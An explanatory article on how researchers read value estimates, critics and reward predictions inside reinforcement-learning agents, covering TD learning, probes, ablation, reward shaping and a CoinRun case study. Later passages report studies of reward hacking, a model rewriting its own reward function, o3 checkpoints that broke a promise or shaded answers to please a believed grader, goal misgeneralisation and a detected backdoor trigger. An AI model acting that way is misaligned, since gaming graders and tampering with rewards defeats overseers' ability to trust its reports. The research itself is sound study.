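# Reading value estimates and reward predictions inside trained AI agents

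## Rewards, value estimates and where they sit in a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software by trial and error. The software, or agent, observes a situation and takes an action, and the training process assigns the result a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Developers have used these methods to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models.

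Many of these agents contain, somewhere in their networks, a running estimate of how much reward is still to come, and researchers can often read it. This estimate might show what the agent pursues, or it might only show what training fitted one part of the network to predict. Treating it as a measure of what the agent wants may therefore be a mistake.

### Reward, return and value

Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. The return $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

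$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose an agent in a corridor will pick up a coin on the third step from now, for a reward of 10, and will receive no other reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward on the first step counts in full, one on the second is multiplied by 0.9, and one on the third by 0.81. The return is therefore 8.1. It rises to 9 after one step and to 10 after two, just before the agent collects the coin.

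Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, and it favours quick routes. A discount of 0.9 is equivalent to assuming that the episode has a one-in-ten chance of ending at every step. The designer has to choose the discount. In Murphy's example of a short corridor with a reward of 1 at the end, a discount of 0 makes every move except the last worthless, while a discount of 1 can make stepping back from the goal worth as much as stepping towards it.

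Nobody knows the return until the episode is over. A value estimate is a prediction of it from the current situation $s$, for an agent that acts by a particular policy $\pi$ (the policy is the part that chooses actions):

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

Value depends on the policy $\pi$. The same corridor has a value of 8.1 under a policy that always takes the coin, 4.05 under one that takes it on schedule half the time and otherwise never takes it, and 0 under one that always walks past. A correct value estimate therefore reflects both the reward and how the agent behaves.

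The action value, or Q-value, written $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. If the agent stands still for one step and then goes for the coin, its return is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, so standing still has an advantage of 7.29 − 8.1 = −0.81.

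Training also needs a way to correct these estimates without waiting for the end of every episode. The usual tool is the temporal-difference error, which compares the estimate before a step with the reward received plus the discounted estimate after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

While the coin stays in its usual place, the errors are zero: 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 on the first step, and 10 + 0 − 10 on the last. If the coin is removed and nothing in view shows that it is missing, the estimates still climb from 8.1 to 9 to 10, and the final step produces an error of 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. If instead the empty spot comes into view after the first step and the estimate drops to 0 there, the error occurs on that first step and is −8.1. The timing of the error therefore shows when information about the missing coin first affected the estimate.

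Learning then adds a fraction of its error to each estimate, $V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\delta_t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the error of −10 lowers the last estimate from 10 to 9. On the next run, the error one step earlier is 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, so the correction gradually spreads backwards along the corridor.

Temporal-difference learning, which corrects estimates partly by using other estimates, can diverge. Murphy describes a seven-state example where every reward is zero, so the true value of every state is zero, but the parameters of the value estimate grow without bound. This happens because temporal-difference learning is combined with an approximate value function and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. A strange value estimate can therefore be the result of a learning failure and have nothing to do with the agent's goals.

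### Four places to look

A value estimate is easiest to read from a critic, a part of the agent trained to output one. Murphy describes a common design in which a single network ends in two branches, or heads. One, called the value head, outputs the value estimate as a single number, and the other outputs the action choices. Researchers read the estimate by running the network and recording that number. Murphy also reports an argument that the policy and critic should have separate networks because they need different kinds of features. If that's right, a feature that matters to the critic may be of little use to the policy.

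A reward predictor outputs the reward for a single step, without counting later rewards. It is usually part of a world model, a learned simulator in which an agent can try out actions. On the three steps to the coin, a correct reward predictor gives 0, 0 and 10, while a correct critic gives 8.1, 9 and 10. Mistaking the reward predictions for value estimates would make the coin seem to matter only at the last step.

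Many policies have neither part. Any estimate they carry is in their hidden activations, the unlabelled intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small add-on to predict reward from a language model's hidden state at each step of its answer. The only actual reward is a yes-or-no mark at the end, and temporal-difference errors spread it back over the earlier steps. The paper avoids fitting the add-on directly to the final mark because the add-on could then base its predictions on fixed cues in the question instead of how the answer is going.

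The last place is a language model's log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that it gives to pieces of text. Here the estimate is implicit. After training on human preferences, a researcher takes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and compares its probability under the trained model $\pi$ with its probability under the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$$

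where $\beta$ sets the scale. If the log-probability has gone from −42 to −40, the implicit reward is $2\beta$. No neuron has to hold this number. It comes from comparing two models.

### Tools for reading activations

The basic tool for reading hidden activations is the probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from them. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes how to train one on a robot policy. The method is to run recorded observations through the policy, store the activations $h$ at each layer, pair each set with the true value of the target at that moment, fit a linear function $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$ on part of the data, and test it on the rest. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction rises as the activations move along it. A non-linear probe adds one or more layers between the activations and the prediction, so it can also find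 quantities that are not encoded linearly.

That extra power is also a problem, because a strong enough probe can learn the answer by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this effect in probes trained to name each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, every word in the vocabulary got a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned those tags, so any success on them came from the probe memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a non-linear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the non-linear one, though their accuracy on the real tags was almost the same. Shrinking the non-linear probe's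 hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

Value is a number rather than a category label, so the control has to be adapted. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geography, randomly shuffles the targets ten times and reports one minus the ratio of the error on the real targets to the average error on the shuffled ones. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than on shuffled targets scores 0. Another common check is to fit the same probe to the activations of an untrained network and compare the two scores.

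Even these controls can miss a probe that only tracks time. In the corridor, the value rises as time passes, so a probe that reads only a step counter would look like an excellent value probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do better than chance from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position in the chain. All 50 of the main probes beat that control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. A value probe that hasn't passed a similar test may only be tracking elapsed time.

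Attribution methods calculate how much each input or hidden feature contributed to an output, such as a value estimate of 8.1, often by measuring how the output would shift if that input or feature changed slightly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these methods can highlight inputs to which the model is insensitive, and that different methods can disagree substantially about the same input.

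A sparse autoencoder needs no target, so it helps when nobody knows what to look for. It learns to reconstruct the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and the researcher then looks at what activates each feature. However, the features can change between training runs of the autoencoder, and they may not match the components the network computes with. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoder features didn't consistently beat simple linear methods at probing. Since the target is known in advance for value, a linear probe seems the sensible place to start.

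### Decodable and used

If a probe passes every control, the value is decodable, meaning that the activations contain enough information to recover it. This does not show that the network uses that information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the difference directly. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these models with 78 to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and did about as well on models whose training data mixed the tenses. In a further comparison, probes reached 60 to 63% on models that started with random word representations, which suggests that much of the information came from the pretrained ones.

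Value estimates are especially easy to misread with a probe. If a policy tracks its distance to the coin in order to steer, a probe can convert that distance into a value of 8.1, 9 or 10, whether or not the policy computes a value. Where a value head shares a network with the policy, training has pushed the shared layers to carry the information the head needs. We should therefore expect to find value in those layers, but the part of the network that picks actions may not use it.

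To test for use, researchers have to interfere. Ablation switches something off and records what changes. With a probe direction $w$ in hand, they can remove just that component of the activations,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and let the rest of the network run on. If behaviour changes, that's evidence that the information mattered. As Barez and colleagues caution, though, the removal may damage neighbouring information too, and if nothing changes the network may simply hold a second copy. Steering adds instead of removing: $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, with $v$ a chosen direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. If pushing up "value" reliably changes the actions, the direction has a causal influence on them. It could still work by a side route that the network never takes unaided, and a direction found in one setting may fail in another.

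*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) combines several of these checks on policies trained by reinforcement learning, in environments with a hidden state that changes by fixed rules. A linear probe reads the state from the policy's features. The experimenters then edit the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the chosen action changes as the rules imply. They compare this with the effect of an equally large edit in a random direction. They also run the probe on random play, because an agent can make its state easy to guess by staying within a few familiar states. Value probes have the same problem when an agent nearly always wins, because there is very little variation to explain.

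A quantity can be useful even if we only know that it can be decoded. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detected the hidden trigger in a deliberately backdoored language model almost perfectly. A probe can work as an alarm without explaining the mechanism, but a claim about what an agent pursues needs causal evidence.

### The reward, the prediction and the goal

Even when a value estimate demonstrably drives behaviour, it is easy to confuse three things with similar names. The reward is the number assigned in training, here 10 for touching the coin. The prediction is an estimate of that number computed by some part of the network, such as the critic's 8.1. The pursued goal is the outcome the policy steers towards, including in situations unlike training. It might be the coin, or it might be the end of the corridor, where the coin always lay during training.

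The three usually match in training, so they're easy to confuse. They can differ even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it goal misgeneralisation when an agent learns a goal that earns high reward in training but not out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those it trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard case, a video-game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level.

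People disagree about how closely trained agents' goals follow reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Its argument against expecting such agents covers policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly. The writer Gwern, whose reply prompted the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that the dispute is hard to settle by watching an agent train, because an agent that wants reward itself, one with a bundle of learned habits and one with an unrelated long-term aim can all behave in ways that score well.

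Looking at the critic doesn't automatically tell us which of those agents we have. If they act alike in training, they collect the same rewards, and a critic trained alongside any of them would learn much the same values. Cases where the coin has moved are more informative. The policy may then head for the coin or for its old location, and the critic's estimate may rise when either comes into view, regardless of where the policy heads.

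## How the value estimate is connected to the agent's choices

An agent's value estimate may rise when a coin comes into view, but the rise doesn't necessarily affect where the agent goes. Some agents compare value estimates each time they choose an action. Others use them only during training, and their developers could delete the critic, the part that produces the estimates, from the finished agent without changing its actions. One way to compare designs is to ask how altering the estimate after training would affect the agent's actions.

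### From Q-learning to agents without a critic

The connection is most direct in deep Q-learning. The network outputs an action value for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest one, so there is no separate policy. Training moves each action value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

When the agent is three steps from the coin in the corridor, walking on has an action value of 8.1 and standing still has 7.29. If someone adds 1 to the estimate for standing still, the agent stops and stays there, because it faces the same comparison at every step. If someone adds 1 to both estimates, it still walks on. The agent's choice depends only on the differences between the estimates, so a Q-network can be badly wrong about how much reward to expect and still play well.

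Game programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero use value estimates to look ahead. Before each move, the program runs many simulations through a tree of possible continuations. At each step, it favors moves with a high average value so far and gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and the program includes that score in the average for each move that led there. Altering the scores would change how the program plays, but less predictably than in Q-learning, because each average combines scores from many positions, and AlphaZero uses the real result instead of an estimate when a simulation reaches the end of the game. Altering only the current position's score should not affect which move the program chooses, since every candidate move starts from that position.

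Another group of agents has a separate policy, or actor, that learns to choose whatever the critic rates highly. Murphy describes deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions such as how hard to turn a joint. Training works out how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, then adjusts the actor $\mu_\theta$ to move the action in the better direction:

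$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\big]$$

The actor in DDPG learns from the critic rather than directly from reward, so it also learns to exploit the critic's mistakes. TD3, a successor to DDPG, counters overestimation by training two critics and using the lower of their two estimates to build its training targets. In Dreamer, a world model simulates the next few steps, a reward predictor and a critic estimate the return, and the actor learns to raise that estimate. In all three methods, the trained actor runs without the critic, so altering the critic after training affects behaviour only if training resumes. The actor would then start to move towards whatever the altered critic favours.

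Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training game agents, robots and language models, gives the critic a smaller role. The agent acts for a while, and the critic estimates the value of each situation along the way. Training then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the estimate and less likely otherwise. PPO limits how much changing an action's probability can improve the training objective on each batch. The critic only supplies the baseline and is not used once the agent is deployed.

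When the policy and value head share a network, changing the value head's last layer affects only the value estimate, but changing the shared activations may also affect the agent's actions, even if the policy doesn't use the value estimate.

Separate networks avoid that problem, but value can still be decodable from a policy network that wasn't trained to predict it. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Compared with a shared network, a separate actor (the policy network) held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, while a separate critic held 35% more. Both held more information about value, with increases of 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic.

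Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers use to train language models to reason, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and scores them, then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of four answers score 1 and the other two score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The group average is a value estimate for the prompt, but it comes from sampling and is not used after the update. The finished model therefore has no critic to alter, and any value estimate it carries must be in its activations.

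### Why a wrong baseline can be harmless

A critic used as a baseline can be very wrong without changing what the policy learns on average. The simplest policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

$$G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the return sets the size of the push. Now subtract a baseline $b(s)$ from the return. The average effect of the subtracted part, over the actions the policy might take, is

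$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together, and the pushes cancel. The proof works only if $b$ is the same for every action, because otherwise $b$ could not be taken outside the sum.

Suppose a policy picks A or B with equal probability, A returns 10 and B returns 8. Let a single parameter control the log-odds of A, so that the gradient is +0.5 when the agent picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. Without a baseline, the pushes are +5 and −4, which average +0.5. With a baseline of 9, both pushes are +0.5. With an absurd baseline of 100, they are −45 and +46, and the average is still +0.5. A good critic makes learning much less noisy, but it doesn't change the average direction. (PPO's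 limit on updates depends on the sign of the advantage, so the result holds exactly only for the plain gradient.)

Most agents are updated before the full return is known, using the critic to estimate the rest. This is called bootstrapping. The simplest bootstrapped advantage is the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$, which subtracts $V(s_t)$ and adds $V(s_{t+1})$. Errors in $V(s_t)$ don't bias the policy update, because it is only a baseline. Errors in $V(s_{t+1})$ can, because the next situation depends on the action.

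Suppose action A leads to a room worth 10 and action B to a room worth 8, with no immediate reward and no discounting. If the critic wrongly values B's room at 12, the average push toward A becomes −0.5, and the policy learns to choose the worse room.

PPO usually softens this with generalized advantage estimation, which blends errors over many steps:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

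At $\lambda = 0$ this is the one-step version. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. In between, the estimate $k$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^k \lambda^{k-1}(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, overrating B's room by 4 adds only 0.2 to B's advantage, too little to reverse the preference. But if the critic overrates everything that follows B, these small contributions add up.

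Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic also affects exploration and the data the agent collects, because it tends to bias policy updates in ways that make its own predictions easier to learn. Some additional training objectives improved the critic's predictions but could keep the policy from reaching the best behaviour. A critic that is idle after training may therefore have greatly influenced the policy, even though altering it now would not change the agent's choices.

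### A policy that always walks right

A critic can perfectly predict the return of an agent that walks right at every step, whatever is in front of it. In an example where each coin gives a reward of 10, the critic's estimate is 0 in an empty corridor and 8.1 with a coin three steps to the right. An attribution method would correctly trace the increase to the coin, but the coin has no effect on the agent's actions.

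If the coin is instead one step to the left, the value estimate is 0, because this agent will never collect it. A perfect action-value critic would give 10 for stepping left and 0 for stepping right. A Q-learning agent with those estimates would turn around, but a PPO agent would keep walking right. More training wouldn't help the PPO agent if its probability of stepping left were exactly zero, because a policy gradient only learns from actions the agent tries.

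Conversely, an agent can pursue something that correctly lowers its critic's value estimate. For example, an agent might chase coins because of earlier training, while its current reward comes only from reaching a door. A perfect critic for that agent would lower its estimate when a coin appeared off the path, because the agent would detour to the coin and reach the door later.

If the critic were perfectly accurate in every state, its estimates would tell us something about the policy. With a coin on the left, the estimate would stay at 0 for an agent that always walks right and rise for one that seeks coins. But this is information about behaviour, which we could get more easily by watching the agent. And if the coin was always on the right during training, a real critic has had no training on states where it is on the left.

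### Recovering the reward, and reward shaping

Value estimates are better evidence about what training rewarded. If the critic is accurate and the outcome of each step is certain, rearranging the definition of value gives the reward along the agent's own path:

$$r_t = V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Subtracting 0.9 times the next value from the current value gives the reward at each step. On the way to the coin, the results are 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, then 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, then 10 − 0 = 10, so the calculation correctly places the reward at the coin. If chance affects the outcome, using the average next value gives the average reward.

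Even with a perfect critic, the method needs the right discount factor. Someone who assumed no discounting would get −0.9, −1 and 10, and might conclude that training penalised every step. The method also gives no information about actions the agent never takes. If the agent always walks right, the reward for a coin on the left can't be recovered from its state values.

Knowing the reward still doesn't pin down the goal, because very different rewards can favour the same behaviour. Designers often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. One kind of bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each situation a number $\Phi(s)$, with zero at the end of the episode, and adds

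$$\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward at each step. When these bonuses are added up over an episode with discounting, everything cancels except the starting term. Every value therefore falls by the same amount as the action values in that situation:

$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The differences between actions stay the same, so the best action does too.

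This can leave a perfectly accurate critic with no response to the coin, even when the agent pursues it every time. If $\Phi$ is set to the original values of 8.1, 9 and 10, the shaped reward for each step towards the coin is zero, including the last one (10 + 0 − 10 = 0). The value estimate is therefore zero all the way along the corridor. Standing still gives 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81, so walking to the coin remains the best choice.

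### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* mentions reward shaping as a prominent counterexample to the view that rewards express what is ultimately worth having. Its main argument is about policy-gradient training, where the return scales an update and strengthens whatever computation led to the action. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens habits about them. If the robot later learns what the button does, those habits give it no reason to press the button.

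Training does select for agents that get high reward, but the essay answers this objection by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

Part of this argument is weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start, as Turner acknowledged in 2025. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. Much of what people call reward hacking, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, passes the task in an unintended way but needn't involve pursuing the reward signal itself. When Anthropic tried to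 lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials.

Critics of the essay also point out that policy-gradient training can produce a network that learns from reward without further training. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward, and which lever does so sometimes changes. A network with no memory will keep pulling the old lever after a change until someone retrains it. A network that receives its past rewards as input can learn to switch after a few failures, even with its weights frozen. The second network's choices depend on reward while it is running, even though the same training algorithm produced both.

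In January 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Fitness-Seekers*, which argues that pursuing reward is a simple goal that works in every training task, so training may strengthen it more often than a habit that helps in only one. The paper adds that pursuing reward takes less reasoning than pursuing a hidden long-term aim, because an agent with such an aim has to work out that scoring well serves it.

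The same argument also supports several similar goals, however. An agent might pursue the return that follows its current action, which is what an action value predicts. When a language model gets a single reward at the end of an episode, as is standard, this agent behaves the same as one that pursues reward for the whole episode. Or an agent might pursue deployment, with or without reward. The word "reward" is also ambiguous. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes the reward figure in the log files from the reward that training uses, and inflating only the logged figure gives an agent no advantage in training.

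The best experimental evidence for reward-seeking comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety lab Apollo Research. The researchers took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and a user or developer who preferred the opposite, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured the difference in how often the two copies used the style. For example, if the copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded the style used it 80% of the time and the other copy used it 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's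 favour.

The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while comparisons that left out the grader stayed near zero. In one test, finishing a task required breaking a promise not to use a restricted tool. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did. As a check on the method, the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that training another model to reward-hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33% to 86%.

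This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes a grader wants. It's weaker evidence for a reward optimizer in the essay's sense, which would have to reliably choose reward over completing the task. In one example that comes close, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, saw a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that values approval in itself and one that seeks it to protect some other aim. They also didn't read a value estimate, so the result doesn't show whether the model has one.

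### When the critic's judgement becomes the goal

An agent could also pursue whatever its critic rates highly, rather than reward itself. The essay *Human preferences as RL critic values* argues that people work roughly like this. When someone imagines the outcome of a plan, a critic-like system in the brain estimates how good it would be, and that estimate guides the choice. The estimate also trains habits that later operate without planning. If an artificial agent worked the same way, its critic would be a convenient place to read its goals, and perhaps to edit them.

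*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* illustrates the difference between reward and such a critic with an imaginary agent and a simple-minded demon that keeps editing the agent's desires to match the reward signal. If the agent has 10 points of desire for something that then brings a reward of −5, the demon reduces the desire. But the demon doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, so it edits by rules of thumb. Until the demon edits a desire, the agent acts on it, even if it differs from the reward.

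A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* objected that heroin would excite the brain's reward system, yet most people neither want it nor plan to get it. The commenter argued that this aversion comes from the person's history and is stored in the actor, so reading the critic alone would miss it. The author replied that the critic trained the actor and also evaluates the imagined consequences of taking heroin, including addiction, whenever the person stops to think about them.

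An agent could use its critic to plan some decisions and make others from habit. If someone edited the critic's estimate for an outcome, the agent could change its planned decisions immediately, but its habitual ones would stay the same until further training.

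## Tracing what a critic's estimate responds to

A critic's estimate is a single number, so it doesn't show which parts of the situation produced it. An estimate of 8.1 might depend on the coin, the wall behind it, or how long the agent has been walking. Researchers can calculate how much each feature of the scene contributed to the number, or train the critic to estimate each part of the reward separately.

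### Reading a CoinRun agent

Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined a critic in unusual detail in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Their agent plays CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The game generates each level from a random seed. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with enemies, buzzsaws and lava in between. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

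Because the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted slightly for the time it will take. Hilton and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth about 90% of the full reward.

The agent trained with PPO for around 2 billion steps. Its network has no memory and takes one small image at a time as input. The policy and the value head share every layer except the last, which outputs nine numbers for the actions and one for the value estimate. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

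To trace the estimate, Hilton and colleagues started from the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. This layer has 32 detectors, or channels. The simplest attribution method multiplies each activation by the slope of the value estimate with respect to it, but this fails when a response levels off. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.1 as a coin detector's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the slope is zero, and the coin would get no credit. Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, which averages the slope while scaling all the activations up from zero:

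$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

Here $a$ is the layer's activations, $F$ computes the value estimate from them, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the example, the average slope is 0.05, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct 0.1. The attributions add up to the actual estimate minus $F(0)$, the estimate when all the layer's activations are zero.

This gives thousands of numbers for every image. To group them, the researchers collected attributions from a few thousand images and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as a sum of a few patterns with no negative values. Attributions can be negative, so they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Each pattern was a combination of channels, usually dominated by one. They labelled the patterns by looking at the parts of game images that activated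 them most, and found detectors for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others. Unlike the concept probes used on chess and Go networks, this method needs no list of concepts in advance.

Coins usually raised the value estimate and enemies usually lowered it, but some attributions had the wrong sign. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens when features occur together. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both predict equally well in training, but they attribute very different amounts to the coin. A positive attribution to the coin also doesn't rule out the kind of agent that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes, which usually runs past the coin when it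 has been moved.

### False coins and hand edits

Hilton and colleagues then looked for mistakes by using generalized advantage estimation to find steps where events turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted.

In one case, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. Attribution traced the jump to the coin detector, which had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step, mainly because the buzzsaw detector responded to the agent's own character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw in view contributed less. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did. The account of the false buzzsaw is a little less certain, because most features in that image had large positive and negative attributions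 at once, and the researchers had no good explanation for this.

To test the features, they edited the next layer's weights by hand so that it ignored the buzzsaw direction, which amounts to a permanent ablation. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. A similar edit for left-moving enemies raised failures due to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures due to right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

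The edited agent could still detect some buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels by hitting one, far more than the edited agent did with visible buzzsaws. Repeating the edit made the agent at most about 50% blind to buzzsaws before its other abilities suffered. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the attribution analysis had missed.

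These edits show that the policy uses features the researchers found by studying the value estimate. The edited layer feeds both the policy head and the value head, so the edits don't show that the policy uses the estimate itself.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found readable features mainly in the one layer they analysed, where the features corresponded to objects. CoinRun also varies mostly at the level of objects, because it rearranges them randomly but draws them with a small set of images and moves them by a few fixed rules. This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, that readable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training situations are diverse enough at that level. They suggest that an agent trained on too few situations can memorise them, so it doesn't need features that generalise.

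They tested the idea by training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers independently scored eight features per agent on whether each consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table averages their published results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
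|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so training performance didn't reveal the difference between them. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level and its features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. The agent had probably memorised how many steps remained.

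The scoring was subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers also say they could partly guess an agent's number of training levels from the smoothness of its value graph, and that they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. They call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The rise from about 15% to about 85% still seems too large for these flaws to explain entirely, but it comes from one game.

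If the hypothesis is right, narrow training limits what researchers can learn from an agent. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, compares heatmaps of five CoinRun agents, each trained on 10 levels. With so few levels, the heatmaps may mostly show what the agents memorised.

### When saliency maps mislead

A saliency map is a heatmap over the input image that shows which regions affect an output most. Researchers often make one by blurring or covering a small region and recording how much the action scores or the value estimate changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how people use these maps to explain game-playing agents. It found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

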